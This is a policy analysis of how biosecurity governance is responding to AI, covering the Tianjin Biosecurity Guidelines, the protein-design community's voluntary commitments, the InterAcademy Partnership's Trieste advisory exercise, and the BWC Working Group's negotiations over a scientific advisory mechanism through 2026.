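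Outbreaks remain the hardest case. When a new virus appears, vaccine developers everywhere need measurements of how its mutations affect spread and immunity, but these are also the data a cautious committee would most want to restrict. A workable system would need a rule, agreed in advance, for opening access to restricted data in an emergency.

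## Science academies: a code of conduct and a trial of scientific advice on AI

The WHO's framework is long and leaves most choices to governments and institutions. Scientists' own organisations have tried to supply a short code of conduct and regular scientific advice for the BWC, neither of which the treaty's members had agreed on. The code is the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines. The InterAcademy Partnership (IAP) tried out the advice in 2024, with AI as the test topic.

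### The Tianjin guidelines

The guidelines began as a model code of conduct for biologists, which scholars at Tianjin University wrote and China and Pakistan proposed at the BWC's Review Conference in 2016. According to InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP endorses Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines*, the university and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security later worked with IAP to turn the code into general principles, in close contact with the US State Department and the Chinese foreign ministry. This cooperation was unusual at the time. Amber Wang's report on the launch for the South China Morning Post described sustained tension between the US and China over biosecurity, especially over the origins of Covid-19.

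The drafting was quick. Twenty-one scientists and governance experts from 15 countries met online on 8 April 2021 and agreed on the guidelines at a second meeting on 26 May, according to Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Developing Ethical Standards for Life Science Researchers* (2023). IAP endorsed the text in July. In September China's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, presented it to the BWC's members, as Arms Control Association's *China, Pakistan Press BWC on New Guidelines* reports.

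The ten principles take up about two pages. Scientists should use biology for peaceful purposes, know the laws that apply to them, including the ban on biological weapons, and protect the people and animals in their experiments. They should look for security risks at every stage of a project and weigh benefits against harm when they publish. Other principles cover research integrity, regular ethics training, public communication and international cooperation. Institutions should set up oversight and make sure nobody uses their expertise, equipment or facilities for harm. The principles are meant for universities, companies and governments to adapt for their own codes, so they contain no thresholds or penalties.

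The guidelines do not mention AI. Whether they cover AI developers depends on a footnote, reproduced in China and Pakistan's *The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists* (2022), that defines scientists as practitioners "engaged in work that includes biological science", in public or private research, and counts funders, managers and overseers among them. A team that trains a protein model clearly fits this definition, and the biologists whom a chatbot company hires to test its model for dangerous knowledge probably do too. The engineers who train a general-purpose model on text from across the internet probably do not, even though some of that text is about biology. The third principle calls for measures against the misuse of biological products, data, expertise and equipment, and a generous reading could count a model's weights as data. An institution that wants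 to cover AI would do better to add a sentence about it to its own code than to rely on that reading.

### From "endorse" to "acknowledge"

In April 2022 China and Pakistan, with Brazil as co-sponsor, proposed that the Review Conference later that year "endorse" the guidelines. They also wanted states to share their experience of promoting the guidelines and report the results to the following Review Conference. The United States argued for endorsement at the 2022 conference, according to CBW Events' *The opening day of the Seventh Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025). The BWC's members were still debating the wording four years later.

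By October 2025 the verb was weaker. Under the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), States Parties would "welcome" the guidelines as "one of the useful models for voluntary use". On 8 December 2025 the United States said it could not accept a paragraph that approved these guidelines and mentioned no others. CBW Events cites this as an example of domestic political change altering a country's position in Geneva.

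In August 2026, Iran wanted to weaken the verb "acknowledge" further, and the United States wanted to delete the whole sentence. Russia opposed the American proposal, and China said that an earlier text had used "endorse" and that it would accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge", CBW Events reports. The question was still open when the session ended on 21 August.

The American objection is partly reasonable, because a treaty meeting that names a single code gives it a standing that other texts, such as the WHO's framework, do not get. But the states could meet that objection by naming the other texts too, and deleting the reference goes much further. The guidelines are voluntary whichever verb the text uses, so losing the 2022 reporting plan matters more in practice. The October 2025 draft contained no such plan for the guidelines, only a general encouragement to explore wider use of recognised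 guidelines and to exchange good practice. Without reports, the BWC's members have no regular way to learn whether laboratories use the guidelines.

### What protein designers promised

Researchers who design proteins with AI wrote their own commitments without asking a treaty meeting to approve them. The idea came out of an AI safety summit that the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design held in October 2023. On 8 March 2024, the researchers published *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI*, which contains ten voluntary commitments.

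In their most specific commitment, the signatories promise to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders, and to help improve the screening. Screening matters because a protein designed on a computer cannot hurt anybody until someone makes it, which usually starts with an order for synthetic DNA. The signatories also promise to keep evaluating their own software, to deal with "meaningful" risks before they release it, and to limit the release of any system whose risks they cannot resolve. They will work on better evaluation methods, hold regular secure meetings about new capabilities, and report research practices that concern them. The remaining commitments are to avoid research likely to cause overall harm, support the response to outbreaks, explain benefits and risks, and revise the whole list as the field changes.

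The signatories believe that the benefits of current protein-design AI far outweigh the potential for harm, and they warn against overstating risks as an excuse to limit open science. They do not define what counts as a meaningful risk, so a laboratory that wants to publish its model also decides whether there is a good reason not to.

The commitment had more than 100 signatories from more than 20 countries at its launch, according to UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development* (2024). Rosetta Commons' *A global commitment to the responsible development of AI tools* (2024) reported 154 a week later, and by 24 April 2025 there were 186. They include the Nobel laureates Frances Arnold and David Baker, Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz, and researchers at Peking University and other Chinese institutions. All signed as individuals, so the signatures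 do not bind their employers. Researchers from Google DeepMind, which developed the protein-structure model AlphaFold, were not among the early signers, and the company referred GeekWire to Google's own AI principles. The 2025 list includes two people from DeepMind.

| | Tianjin guidelines (2021) | Protein-design commitments (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Who should follow them | Anyone whose work includes biological science, and their institutions | Scientists who develop AI for protein design |
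| AI | No mention | The main subject |
| DNA orders | No specific rule | Buy only from suppliers that screen |
| Release of a risky model | Only the general advice to weigh benefit against harm when publishing | Limit the release if a meaningful risk remains |
| Acceptance | IAP; BWC members still divided in August 2026 | 186 individual signatories in April 2025 |
| Outside check on compliance | None | None |

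The best evidence that the signatories have kept their word comes from meetings. Rosetta Commons (2025), a consortium of more than 100 laboratories that develops protein-design software, reports that it held a roundtable on biosecurity in August 2024 and a related workshop in Copenhagen that November. In January 2025 another workshop brought developers together with biosecurity specialists. *Responsible Biodesign Workshop* (Rivera, Hanke and colleagues, 2025), published that June, sets out the workshop's recommendations for scientists, policymakers and funders. They build on the community commitments and emphasise DNA screening that can cope with AI designs.

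The software itself gives less reason for confidence. NTI's *Risky Business* reports that the large AI companies have at least begun to address misuse, while many developers of biological AI models have not. One of the more careful releases, AlphaFold 3, came from a company that was missing from the first list of signatories. The *Biosecurity Statements Repository*, a catalogue of safety measures for biological AI tools, records that Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs host the model on a secure server and require users to identify themselves. The companies also acknowledge the dual-use risk and brought experts into their risk assessment. This is only one case, but it suggests that a signature is a poor guide to how a developer behaves. The promise about DNA would be the easiest to check, because laboratories keep invoices, but the signatories did not arrange for anyone to inspect them.

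### Can scientists regulate themselves?

Supporters of self-regulation can point to speed and expertise. The protein designers took five months to go from a summit to a list of commitments about a technology they understood. By August 2026, the BWC's members had known about the Tianjin guidelines for almost five years and still could not agree on which verb to use about them. Scientists can also agree across borders when their governments are on bad terms, as Chinese and American scientists did when they wrote the Tianjin guidelines.

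*Strengthening science and technology under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Forman, Stevance and Popovici, 2025) cites a 2021 index in which 183 of 195 countries had no national oversight of worrying dual-use research. Scientists in those countries who ignore a voluntary code have no stricter national law to follow instead.

The main objection is that scientists would be judging their own work. Researchers build careers on releasing tools that other people use, and a developer who withholds a model bears the loss while everyone shares the benefit. A voluntary code also does not bind anyone who declines to sign it, and people who intend harm are the least likely to sign. Even a promise made by the head of a laboratory may lapse when that person changes jobs, since the employer has promised nothing.

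Professional bodies can add some pressure. Under the ethics statement of EBRC, an American engineering-biology consortium, scientists must follow its principles to remain in good standing with the community. Colleagues can withhold that standing, but this matters only to scientists who care about it. Funders and journals have more power because almost every academic needs them. The protein designers themselves suggest that journals could make DNA screening a condition of publication. Editors could then enforce what is now an unchecked promise by asking which company supplied the DNA.

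On this evidence, scientists are good at writing rules quickly but much worse at enforcing them. Their codes are most useful when a funder, journal or government adopts a specific commitment and sets a consequence for breaking it.

### Two days in Trieste

The BWC has no permanent body of scientific advisers, but its members have been negotiating one since 2023. IAP and the US National Academies held an exercise to try out the two-stage design then under discussion, before governments had agreed to it. In this design, a large group open to experts from all States Parties would gather information, and a smaller group would turn it into advice.

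The technical report *Exploring possible impact of AI on Biosecurity and International Cooperation* (InterAcademy Partnership, 2024) describes the exercise. An online meeting on 14 November 2023 was meant to narrow down the questions. For the second meeting, on 27 and 28 February 2024, IAP invited 38 participants from 32 countries to Trieste, Italy, and 20 online observers. The experts came from all five UN regional groups. Peter McGrath of IAP, who had also helped draft the Tianjin guidelines, was the chair. The vice-chairs came from Uganda, Trinidad and Tobago, the United States and Switzerland, and the rapporteurs from Iran and Argentina. Both meetings followed the Chatham House Rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not who said it.

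The participants first heard and discussed three briefings on AI. They then split into two groups, which both answered the same four questions: how AI could help or harm international cooperation under the BWC, and how it could help or harm security. After comparing their answers, they went through a draft report and accepted a preliminary version before they left. One version of the text, the InterAcademy Partnership's *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention*, has a file name dated 10 April 2024, about five months after the exercise began with an online meeting.

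The participants singled out AI-assisted protein design as immediately relevant to the treaty, because someone could use it to design toxins or prions (infectious proteins). They also worried that AI could help people redesign a known pathogen so that it crosses between species, conceal illicit work and spread disinformation about biological threats. But they noted that AI produces only digital designs, and turning these into a substance takes a laboratory, equipment and skilled people. They knew of no reported attempt to develop a biological weapon with AI. Some of the discussion concerned the risk that excitement about AI would distract governments from older threats that are more likely and may be easier to carry out.

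The benefits they listed were better screening of DNA orders, earlier warning of outbreaks, help in tracing the source of an attack, and faster vaccine development. AI could also summarise states' confidence-building reports, if states were willing to put them in a shared digital space.

Participants in one discussion concluded that AI could narrow the gap between rich and poor countries by making information easier to produce and share, while those in another concluded that it could widen the gap because using the tools well takes money and expertise. The technical report attributes this apparent contradiction to the first group leaving out the cost of running and maintaining the tools. That omission is considerable because much of the gap comes from differences in what countries can afford.

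There were also more fundamental disagreements about regulation and data. Some people feared that too much regulation would damage biosecurity. Tighter control of AI tools could also restrict beneficial uses and international cooperation. People argued both for open data, which let others check whether the data are suitable for a model, and for protecting sensitive data from misuse and manipulation. The report does not give the number of people who held each view, so a diplomat could not tell which concerns were widely shared.

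The group did not try to make formal recommendations, but it suggested several next steps, such as a temporary working group of specialists on protein design, an introductory guide to AI for the BWC's members, and making AI a permanent item on a future advisory body's agenda.

### What the organisers learned

The organisers, who were assessing their own event, judged that the two meetings had worked as a proof of concept, both for convening such a body and for its discussions. They attributed much of this success to the academies' networks and reputation as neutral hosts, and planned a separate report on procedure.

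The technical report also points to two weaknesses in the procedure. The first is that the online meeting was meant to focus the questions, but the groups in Trieste raised many of the same issues again. The organisers took this as a sign of how broad the subject is. It could equally mean that the online meeting failed in its purpose, and a real advisory body would have less excuse for such repetition. The second is the timing of a short discussion about who the advice was for and how they might use it. Jonathan Forman, a scientist at an American national laboratory who acted as the group's science adviser, led this discussion at the end, when the participants were about to approve the report.

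A two-day exercise can show that scientists from 32 countries, including Iran and the United States, can discuss AI calmly and accept a common text. This is useful to know because the BWC's diplomats have struggled to agree on much shorter texts. The exercise cannot show how the same people would behave if their governments had nominated them, or if a finding could affect exports or cast suspicion on a country's laboratories. IAP chose whom to invite even for the online stage, whereas any State Party could send an expert to the real version of that stage. The exercise also did not include the hardest part of giving advice, which is recommending something that a government dislikes.

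The exercise also shows how quickly such advice goes out of date. In February 2024 the participants said that one limit of biological design tools was that protein-design software did not scale up to complex systems such as viruses. About a year and a half later, the preprint on AI-designed phages appeared. It used models trained on genomes, so the statement about protein-design software was not necessarily wrong, but a diplomat who relied on it in late 2025 would have been misled about what AI could do with a virus. The proposal to keep AI permanently on the agenda therefore looks sensible.

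### The International Science Council's advice

Forman was also the lead author of the 2025 paper for the International Science Council, a worldwide association of scientific unions and academies. The council set up an expert group in August 2024 to support the BWC Working Group. Forman and colleagues recommend seven steps: create an independent advisory body, choose its priorities systematically, look ahead for new developments, learn from the governments that use the advice, involve a wide range of disciplines and regions, support the norm against biological weapons, and communicate in a way policymakers can use.

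The need for scientific advice is clear from the period between the Review Conferences of 2016 and 2022, when only twelve States Parties and the group of non-aligned countries submitted papers on science and technology or on how to organise scientific advice. The others largely had to rely on what those few chose to write about.

Several of the more detailed proposals address problems seen in Trieste. A government that asks for advice should explain why it needs the advice and how it will use it. The body's chair should be able to comment on a request, so that scientists are not given a political question presented as a technical one. The experts should also be free to raise topics themselves, because a work programme that governments set every year or every five years may not keep up with the science.

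To choose among topics, the experts could score each one from 1 to 5 on criteria such as relevance to the treaty, technical maturity, urgency, potential benefits and potential for weaponisation. Forman and colleagues offer ten criteria as a starting point. AI-assisted protein design would probably score high on both benefits and weaponisation. That is a good reason to study it first, but it is not enough to decide whether a government should restrict it.

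The states' draft would have the advisory body work by consensus and include minority views. Forman and colleagues worry that governments would look at the nationality of the dissenters and accept or reject the science on that basis. They suggest making recommendations only where the experts agree, and otherwise setting out all the views and what remains unresolved, without identifying the nationality of the people who hold them. The body could also state its level of confidence in a finding. Leaving out nationalities would protect an expert who disagrees with colleagues from a friendly country, or with their own government, but readers could not tell whether the doubts came from independent experts or from several people whose governments wanted the same outcome. The Trieste report names the three experts who gave the briefings and summarises what each said, but does not attribute the views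 from the later discussions.

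## The Biological Weapons Convention's proposed scientific advisory mechanism

The advisory body that Forman and colleagues wanted to improve exists only in a draft text. As of 4 December 2026, three days before the BWC Working Group's last scheduled session, governments had provisionally agreed on most of the text but had adopted none of it.

The treaty's members currently get scientific advice irregularly, from ad hoc expert panels and occasional papers by national delegations (International Science Council, 2025). A government with few biologists of its own has no regular source of advice on topics such as genome-design models, the AI models that write DNA sequences for whole viruses. The Chemical Weapons Convention already has a permanent scientific board to advise its members.

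### The 2022 mandate

The 2022 Review Conference created the BWC Working Group to develop "specific and effective measures, including possible legally-binding measures" that would strengthen the treaty. The group's draft report reproduces its mandate, which covers seven topics: cooperation under Article X, science and technology, confidence-building, compliance and verification, national laws, help for states under biological attack, and the treaty's organisation and finances.

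The conference also decided to develop two permanent mechanisms. One would review science and technology and advise the States Parties. The other would support cooperation under Article X, which covers sharing equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes. The conference did not design either mechanism but asked the Working Group for recommendations.

The Working Group received 15 working days a year from 2023 to 2026, and the conference urged it to finish before the end of 2025 if possible. The group cannot create the advisory mechanism itself. Once it has adopted a report, the Review Conference due in 2027 must decide, unless the States Parties call a special conference earlier. A single state can block the mechanism either in the Working Group, which decides by consensus, or at the later conference.

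### Three bodies with no power to decide

The proposed design has two standing bodies and allows for temporary ones. Every State Party could nominate one expert to the Review Group, which could therefore have up to 189 members. The group would meet for four days a year and write a broad review of its assigned topics. A Reporting Committee of up to 25 people would then consider the same topics in two three-day meetings and write a report with findings and recommendations. The States Parties could also set up a temporary working group of up to 15 members, some from outside the mechanism, to address a narrow technical question.

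The experts would serve as individuals, although governments nominate them. Under the October 2025 draft, they must be citizens of States Parties, so someone whose only nationality is Israeli could not take part. Committee members would come from research institutions, universities, biological companies and military organisations. AI developers are not on that list, though the chair of a temporary group could invite experts from industry. This is a gap when the question is about AI models, because developers know the most about their own models. They also have the most to gain from a reassuring answer, which is a reason to take evidence from them but leave the writing to others.

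The Review Conference would choose the broad themes by consensus. In the October 2025 draft, the annual Meeting of States Parties could then assign specific topics within a theme, and both governments and the experts could propose topics. The United Nations' *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*, an automatic transcript of a meeting on 18 August 2026, records delegations discussing a version in which the Review Group could also take up any other topic the States Parties approved. Russia withheld its agreement that day, but delegations settled a revised paragraph on topics three days later.

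The experts would adopt their reports by consensus, and the reports would include "different and any minority views". When delegations discussed this in February 2026, many that wanted consensus reports accepted that a report could set out who holds which view. An expert who disagrees with a finding would then have less reason to block the whole report, but could still block it.

The mechanism would have no authority over policy. It could report that genome-design models had made a certain virus easier to build, but it could not tell a government to restrict such a model or a company to withhold one. Speakers at a panel that UNIDIR held in August 2026 agreed that it should stay strictly advisory. Governments probably wouldn't agree to the mechanism without that limit, since those that refuse inspections are unlikely to take orders from a committee of scientists.

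Delegations changed several parts of the design during 2026:

| Part of the design | Draft of 1 October 2025 | Position after the August 2026 session |
|---|---|---|
| Review Group | One expert per state, four days a year | Unchanged; meetings in person in Geneva |
| Reporting Committee | 25 members in one passage, "up to 25" in another | "Up to 25"; may also meet informally online |
| Temporary groups | Up to 15 members, "for a limited time" | "For a specific time", with 60 days' notice that members can shorten |
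| Chair and vice-chairs | The annual meeting or the Review Conference appoints them | The Review Group would choose them from its members; text mostly agreed |
| Reports to states | The committee reports to the annual meeting | The Review Group reports to states each year; the Review Conference gets a five-year compilation |
| Vacancies on the committee | The president of the Review Conference appoints a replacement | States meet informally to decide on one |
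| New staff | Three | Number left blank in February |

The staffing plan was unclear even before delegations removed the number of staff. The Implementation Support Unit has four full-time posts, one of them temporary. The October 2025 draft would make all four permanent and add three. One annex assigns the three new people only to the advisory mechanism, while another also assigns them to the cooperation mechanism and several other new tasks. If the second annex is correct, ten days of expert meetings a year would depend on part of three people's time.

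### How long an answer would take

Suppose the Review Conference ends in mid-December 2027 (the States Parties have not yet set the dates), adopts the mechanism and chooses AI in biology as a theme. Suppose also that one government wants to know whether genome-design models could help someone make a virus that infects people.

The mechanism's chair would first invite nominations, which governments would have 60 days to submit. Under the October 2025 draft, the list of nominees must reach the States Parties at least 45 days before the Review Group meets. Together these periods take 105 days, but the same draft schedules the group's meeting within 90 days of the conference. If governments use the full 60 days, the group would meet at the end of March 2028. Its experts would spend four days on their topics and pass a review to the Reporting Committee, which would meet twice, perhaps in June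 and September. The committee's report would go to the annual meeting in December 2028, 12 months after the choice of theme and two years after December 2026.

The newer reporting route could take longer. Iran wanted the committee to send its consolidated report to the Review Group before states saw it. Germany pointed out that the Review Group might already have met by then. If the final text requires this step and the group still meets only once a year, the report would be delayed until the spring of 2029, about 15 months after the theme is chosen.

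A temporary group of specialists in genome design would give a better answer, but would probably take longer. Under the October 2025 draft, the Reporting Committee must first recommend the group. The States Parties then approve the group and its members through two separate silence procedures, in which a proposal passes unless somebody objects in time. The group also needs funding. If the committee recommended it in June 2028, a thorough report by that December would be very difficult, and December 2029 is more realistic.

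The timetable is least suited to unexpected developments. If a developer released an unexpectedly capable model in January 2029, the annual meeting could assign it as a topic that December, and the report would follow in December 2030, almost two years after the release.

A yearly report on what particular AI models can do would often be out of date when diplomats read it. Anthropic alone assessed new models for biological risk in both June and July 2026. Biological AI models appear less often, but the Trieste findings on viruses were out of date within about 19 months. The experts could more usefully study questions whose answers change more slowly, such as how much laboratory work a design still requires or whether removing pathogens from training data gives lasting protection.

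### AI as the first theme

The biosecurity researcher Cassidy Nelson has proposed making AI the mechanism's first theme, which would normally stand for five years. If the 2027 conference chose AI, governments could ask narrower questions within that theme as the models changed. Otherwise, a government with a question about AI would have to persuade the others to approve an extra topic or wait for the 2032 conference.

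According to CBW Events, the Working Group's chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, opened the August 2026 session by citing recent reports of AI-designed viruses. He warned of a gap between what the technology can do and what governments understand about controlling it.

Another candidate is mirror biology, the study of biological building blocks, and possibly organisms, that are mirror images of natural ones. At the same session, Panama, Peru and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security held an event on this field and suggested that the new mechanism could follow it. The worry raised in Trieste about neglecting older threats also counts against putting AI first.

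AI is also too broad a subject for ten days of meetings a year, since it includes protein design, outbreak warning and the screening of DNA orders. A narrower theme, such as AI-assisted biological design, would be more manageable. It would probably have to cover benefits as well as dangers, because the theme must be chosen by consensus and countries that want access to biotechnology have little reason to accept one that covers only the dangers.

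### From December 2024 to August 2026

On the final evening of the Working Group's fifth session, in December 2024, a single State Party undermined the whole year's progress, according to an article reposted on the Longterm Wiki. In August 2025, delegations received the first text that brought all the topics together.

The group then went through a revised draft in December 2025. By the end of the fourth day, after two evening sessions, it had reached page 15 of 29, according to CBW Events' *A visit from the High Representative and a modest change of pace* (2025). It stopped the next day at the top of page 21, with about half the text agreed, CBW Events (2025) reports. The group had missed its target of finishing that year, so it brought five of the working days planned for August 2026 forward to February.

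Meyer marks text in green when delegations have agreed to it in a formal meeting and in yellow when they have agreed only in informal talks. In February 2026 the share of text in either colour rose from about 60% to 75%, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). He allowed each delegation three minutes on a paragraph and two more if somebody proposed new wording. When Russia described the work as a "first reading" of the text, he firmly rejected that description.

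Part of the difficulty was turnover among diplomats. Several organisations had taught diplomats how scientific advice works before the 2022 conference, but Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, estimates that perhaps only a handful of them were still taking part three years later. Some of the others seemed to expect that they could put a question to experts and act on the reply. Guthrie objects that the wording of a question can strongly influence the answer, and that experts may know something important that nobody thought to ask about.

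The August session began worse than February's. Meyer planned to turn yellow text green quickly, but a delegation objected to the first yellow paragraph, and others objected to later ones. He asked why governments sent people to informal talks if they would not stand by the results, and sent everyone home early that afternoon.

The next day, delegations approved a paragraph on annual reports. South Korea, the United Kingdom, France and others then realised that they had also approved the words "for consideration by the review conference", which would have delayed consideration of the reports until a meeting held every five years. Meyer reopened the paragraph and complained that they had lost half an hour for nothing.

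From Wednesday, most of the work took place in small groups in private, and it went better. By the end of the session, 93.5% of the text was green or yellow.

That percentage is easy to overrate because it includes yellow text, which delegations had been refusing to confirm that same week. It also measures length, so a long paragraph on training courses counts for more than a few disputed words about consensus. Even the green paragraphs are agreed only *ad referendum*, which here means that no state is bound by its agreement to any part if the report as a whole fails.

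### What still divides the delegations

Meyer kept the role of consensus out of the formal meetings in August because positions were so far apart. Some governments regard consensus as the foundation of multilateral diplomacy, and others object that it gives every state a veto. For the advisory mechanism, the dispute is partly about renewal. Delegations agreed on 18 August that each Review Conference should decide whether to renew the mechanism, but they did not settle whether that decision must be made "by consensus", which would allow one state to close the mechanism after five years. In February they had also discussed letting the mechanism continue until a conference decides to end it. One state could then prevent its closure if that decision required consensus.

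A related question is whether the annual meetings should act when a Review Conference fails to agree. The 2016 conference could not agree on a programme of work and left the task to the 2017 annual meeting, which adopted one. Supporters of stronger annual meetings want them to be able to do the same if, for example, a conference cannot agree on the members of the Reporting Committee. But the meetings lasted only three days a year in the programme for 2023 to 2026, according to the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025), so they could not take on much.

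Russia, Iran and Cuba opposed sending the experts' annual reports to these meetings. Russia argued that Article XII of the treaty assigns the review of science to the Review Conference. The United Kingdom replied that saving up five annual reports "seriously undermines the value of that scientific advice". The session's most useful result for AI came on 19 August, when delegations found wording under which the Review Group reports to "states parties" every year. They did not settle what else the annual meeting may do.

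CBW Events considers sanctions and export limits probably the hardest subject. Importers and exporters of biological equipment still disagree over refused sales, although earlier Review Conferences accepted language supporting both sides, saying that states should not use the treaty to restrict peaceful transfers of knowledge and technology and also calling for effective export controls. In August, delegations agreed on a paragraph about restrictions by recalling such earlier understandings, but left one of its two sub-paragraphs open.

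Funding for the advisory mechanism itself is less contentious than the fund for the cooperation mechanism. In February delegations agreed that assessed contributions, which States Parties are obliged to pay, would cover the costs of the Reporting Committee's members. Temporary groups could also use voluntary money. On the cooperation fund, India recalled that it was originally meant to rely on assessed contributions and had become voluntary only to reach consensus. The Netherlands wants the European Union to be able to pay into the fund and said it was otherwise unlikely to contribute. The United States resisted money from outside the States Parties but did not make its reasons clear.

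Delegations also disagreed about donors' rights. The October 2025 draft would have let a company or foundation that paid at least 20% of the fund's target attend and speak at its steering group. Some delegations thought this would give funders too much influence, while others doubted that anyone would donate without it. An AI company could in principle gain the right to speak in the cooperation mechanism this way, though it would still have no seat among the scientific advisers.

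The advisory mechanism is hard to separate from these disputes because it and the cooperation mechanism belong to one package. The cooperation mechanism's steering group of 20 states would recommend projects, such as laboratory training, for the voluntary fund to pay for. Some delegations insist that the two mechanisms have equal prominence, and in August they reordered paragraphs so that the two decisions mirrored each other. Linking the mechanisms gives countries that care more about technology than scientific advice a reason to accept both. It also means that disagreements over European funding can delay the advisory mechanism's work, such as an expert report on genome-design models.

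Delegations also argued at length about conflicts of interest. One paragraph would have experts declare any activity that could affect their impartiality, which would matter if, for example, an expert advising on AI owned shares in an AI developer. Meyer asked what would happen if somebody lied, and whether the expert or the government that chose them would be blamed. Russia wanted to delete the paragraph, partly because false accusations could be used to block experts' work. India suggested that declarations be voluntary. Canada and Australia defended them as normal scientific practice that builds trust even without penalties, and the United Kingdom suggested that the chair review the membership of anyone who submits a false statement. The British proposal answers Meyer's question best, because it penalises the expert rather than the government.

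### Who is holding it up

According to CBW Events, the vast majority of delegations broadly support the package, and only Iran and Russia raised objections in recent sessions. A week before the August session, ministers from the two countries agreed to cooperate more closely in forums including the BWC.

Russia was the most open about making its agreement to one paragraph depend on another. On 18 August it refused to confirm several yellow passages on the advisory mechanism until others had confirmed paragraph 16 of the first annex, which in the February draft dealt with verification. It accepted some of the passages' content but withheld confirmation as leverage. Iran mainly wanted the committee's findings to go first to the Review Group, where every state can have an expert, and then to the Review Conference. This order would give smaller countries more control over the advice but also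 delay it.

Those two were not solely to blame. The United States was the only delegation that refused to join a consensus on the geographical balance of the experts, and it also wanted to leave out any reference to gender balance. It was also isolated in its position on outside donors. But it sided with the United Kingdom, France and Germany on annual reports and full disclosure of experts' interests. At one point, it and Iran both asked for more time on the same proposal.

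India has its own objections, for instance that any verification must treat all states equally, but it has also mediated. India and Norway led the small group on sanctions, and much of the text India offered there came from earlier Review Conferences and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The majority wants yearly advice, a fair spread of experts across regions and a wide choice of donors. Many of its delegates feel they have already conceded a lot to get this far.

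### Learning about AI in the meantime

Diplomats are already learning about AI without the proposed mechanism. On the first day of the August session, the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) and the organisation AI Safety Asia ran *Outbreak Unknown*, a simulation of a fast-moving health emergency. Teams of diplomats had to coordinate an international response under uncertainty, then discuss what AI-enabled threats mean for the treaty. They needed no technical background. The exercise is part of a series funded by the European Union.

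Three days later, the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance brought speakers from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory to a 45-minute briefing on what current models can and cannot do in biology. Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins also spoke. Governments could question one Chinese and two American developers together, without a theme, a nomination or a silence procedure.

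UNIDIR and the Implementation Support Unit held a panel the same day on the design of the advisory mechanism. The speakers came from the chemical weapons organisation's scientific board, the United Nations University and the International Science Council. One lesson they drew from the UN Secretary-General's scientific board was that advice has an effect only after someone has put it in terms diplomats understand, for example in a short brief or an informal talk. The two organisers also publish technical briefs on new technologies and the treaty.

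Such events can be held within weeks of a new development, so they fill part of the gap that a yearly report would leave. But the organisers choose the speakers, attendance is voluntary, and nobody has to reconcile what a developer says with what an independent scientist thinks. Small delegations, some with only one person available, may miss a briefing because they are negotiating. An advisory mechanism would be slower, but it would give every government the same assessment, written by experts whom the States Parties had chosen.

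### Before the December session

As of 4 December 2026, the Working Group had used 55 of its 60 working days. The leaders of the small groups planned to continue their consultations during the autumn. UNODA lists the tenth session for 7 to 11 December in Geneva. The annual Meeting of States Parties, which is to set the dates of the Review Conference, follows from 14 to 16 December.

On the last day of the August session, Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference, said he remained optimistic but warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". He thought that in that case the States Parties would not create another such group and would be back where they were in 2021, before they broke a 21-year deadlock.

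Bencini helped to create the group and wants it to succeed, so he had a reason to make failure sound dramatic. But his warning has a precedent, since the collapse of the verification talks in 2001 kept the subject off the agenda for two decades. Guthrie also expects that many governments would refuse to pay for four more years of talks that might lead nowhere. On the other hand, negotiators often make their last concessions only when time has almost run out. The draft would also remain available after a failed session, and the Review Conference could still take up parts of it if every state agreed. Failure would therefore most likely mean a long delay. The ban on biological weapons would stay in force, but the convention's members would continue without regular advice while AI is changing quickly.

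Some individual delegates have begun to wonder whether another forum would work better. Guthrie thinks the obvious choice is the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons. Its members could handle investigations of alleged attacks and the scientific advice they require. The Protocol has no equivalent of the Convention's Article X, so nobody would have to balance two mechanisms against each other.

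The Geneva Protocol would be a poor substitute for the Convention in dealing with AI. It does not ban developing or possessing biological weapons, and AI models are most likely to help at the development stage. It also has no equivalent of the Convention's Article X, so it would lack the main attraction for countries that want cooperation in return for their support. Russia, Iran and the United States are parties to the Protocol too, so changing forums would not remove their objections.

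## The United States' proposal to verify the biological weapons ban with AI

The BWC Working Group's draft would give governments regular scientific advice, but it would not provide inspectors to check whether they comply with the treaty. The United States, which had rejected a draft inspection protocol in 2001, unexpectedly offered in September 2025 to lead a verification effort based on AI.

### The announcement and the side event

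President Donald Trump made the proposal in a speech to the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025. He called on every country to stop developing biological weapons and blamed "reckless experiments overseas" for the Covid-19 pandemic, whose origin is still in dispute. He announced an American-led campaign to make countries comply with the BWC, based on "an AI verification system that everyone can trust", and said he hoped the UN would help.

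The passage took less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech, according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a blog post by somebody who has attended BWC meetings for 29 years. The sentence on verification appears to have come from the prepared text, so it was probably administration policy and not an improvisation. But neither the White House nor the State Department published a plan. That autumn the United States also encouraged other countries to join the initiative at the General Assembly's disarmament committee, as SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats* records. (SIPRI is a peace research institute in Stockholm.)

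More detail was due on 15 December, when Thomas DiNanno, the US Under Secretary of State for arms control, spoke at a side event in Geneva. The first question on the event's flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), was "What exactly is AI?" DiNanno said that AI could help states fill in their annual reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, detect and trace biological incidents, and improve DNA synthesis screening. He said it could "possibly" support verification measures at a later stage. He discussed verification itself in his last paragraph, where he called for new thinking but did not mention AI.

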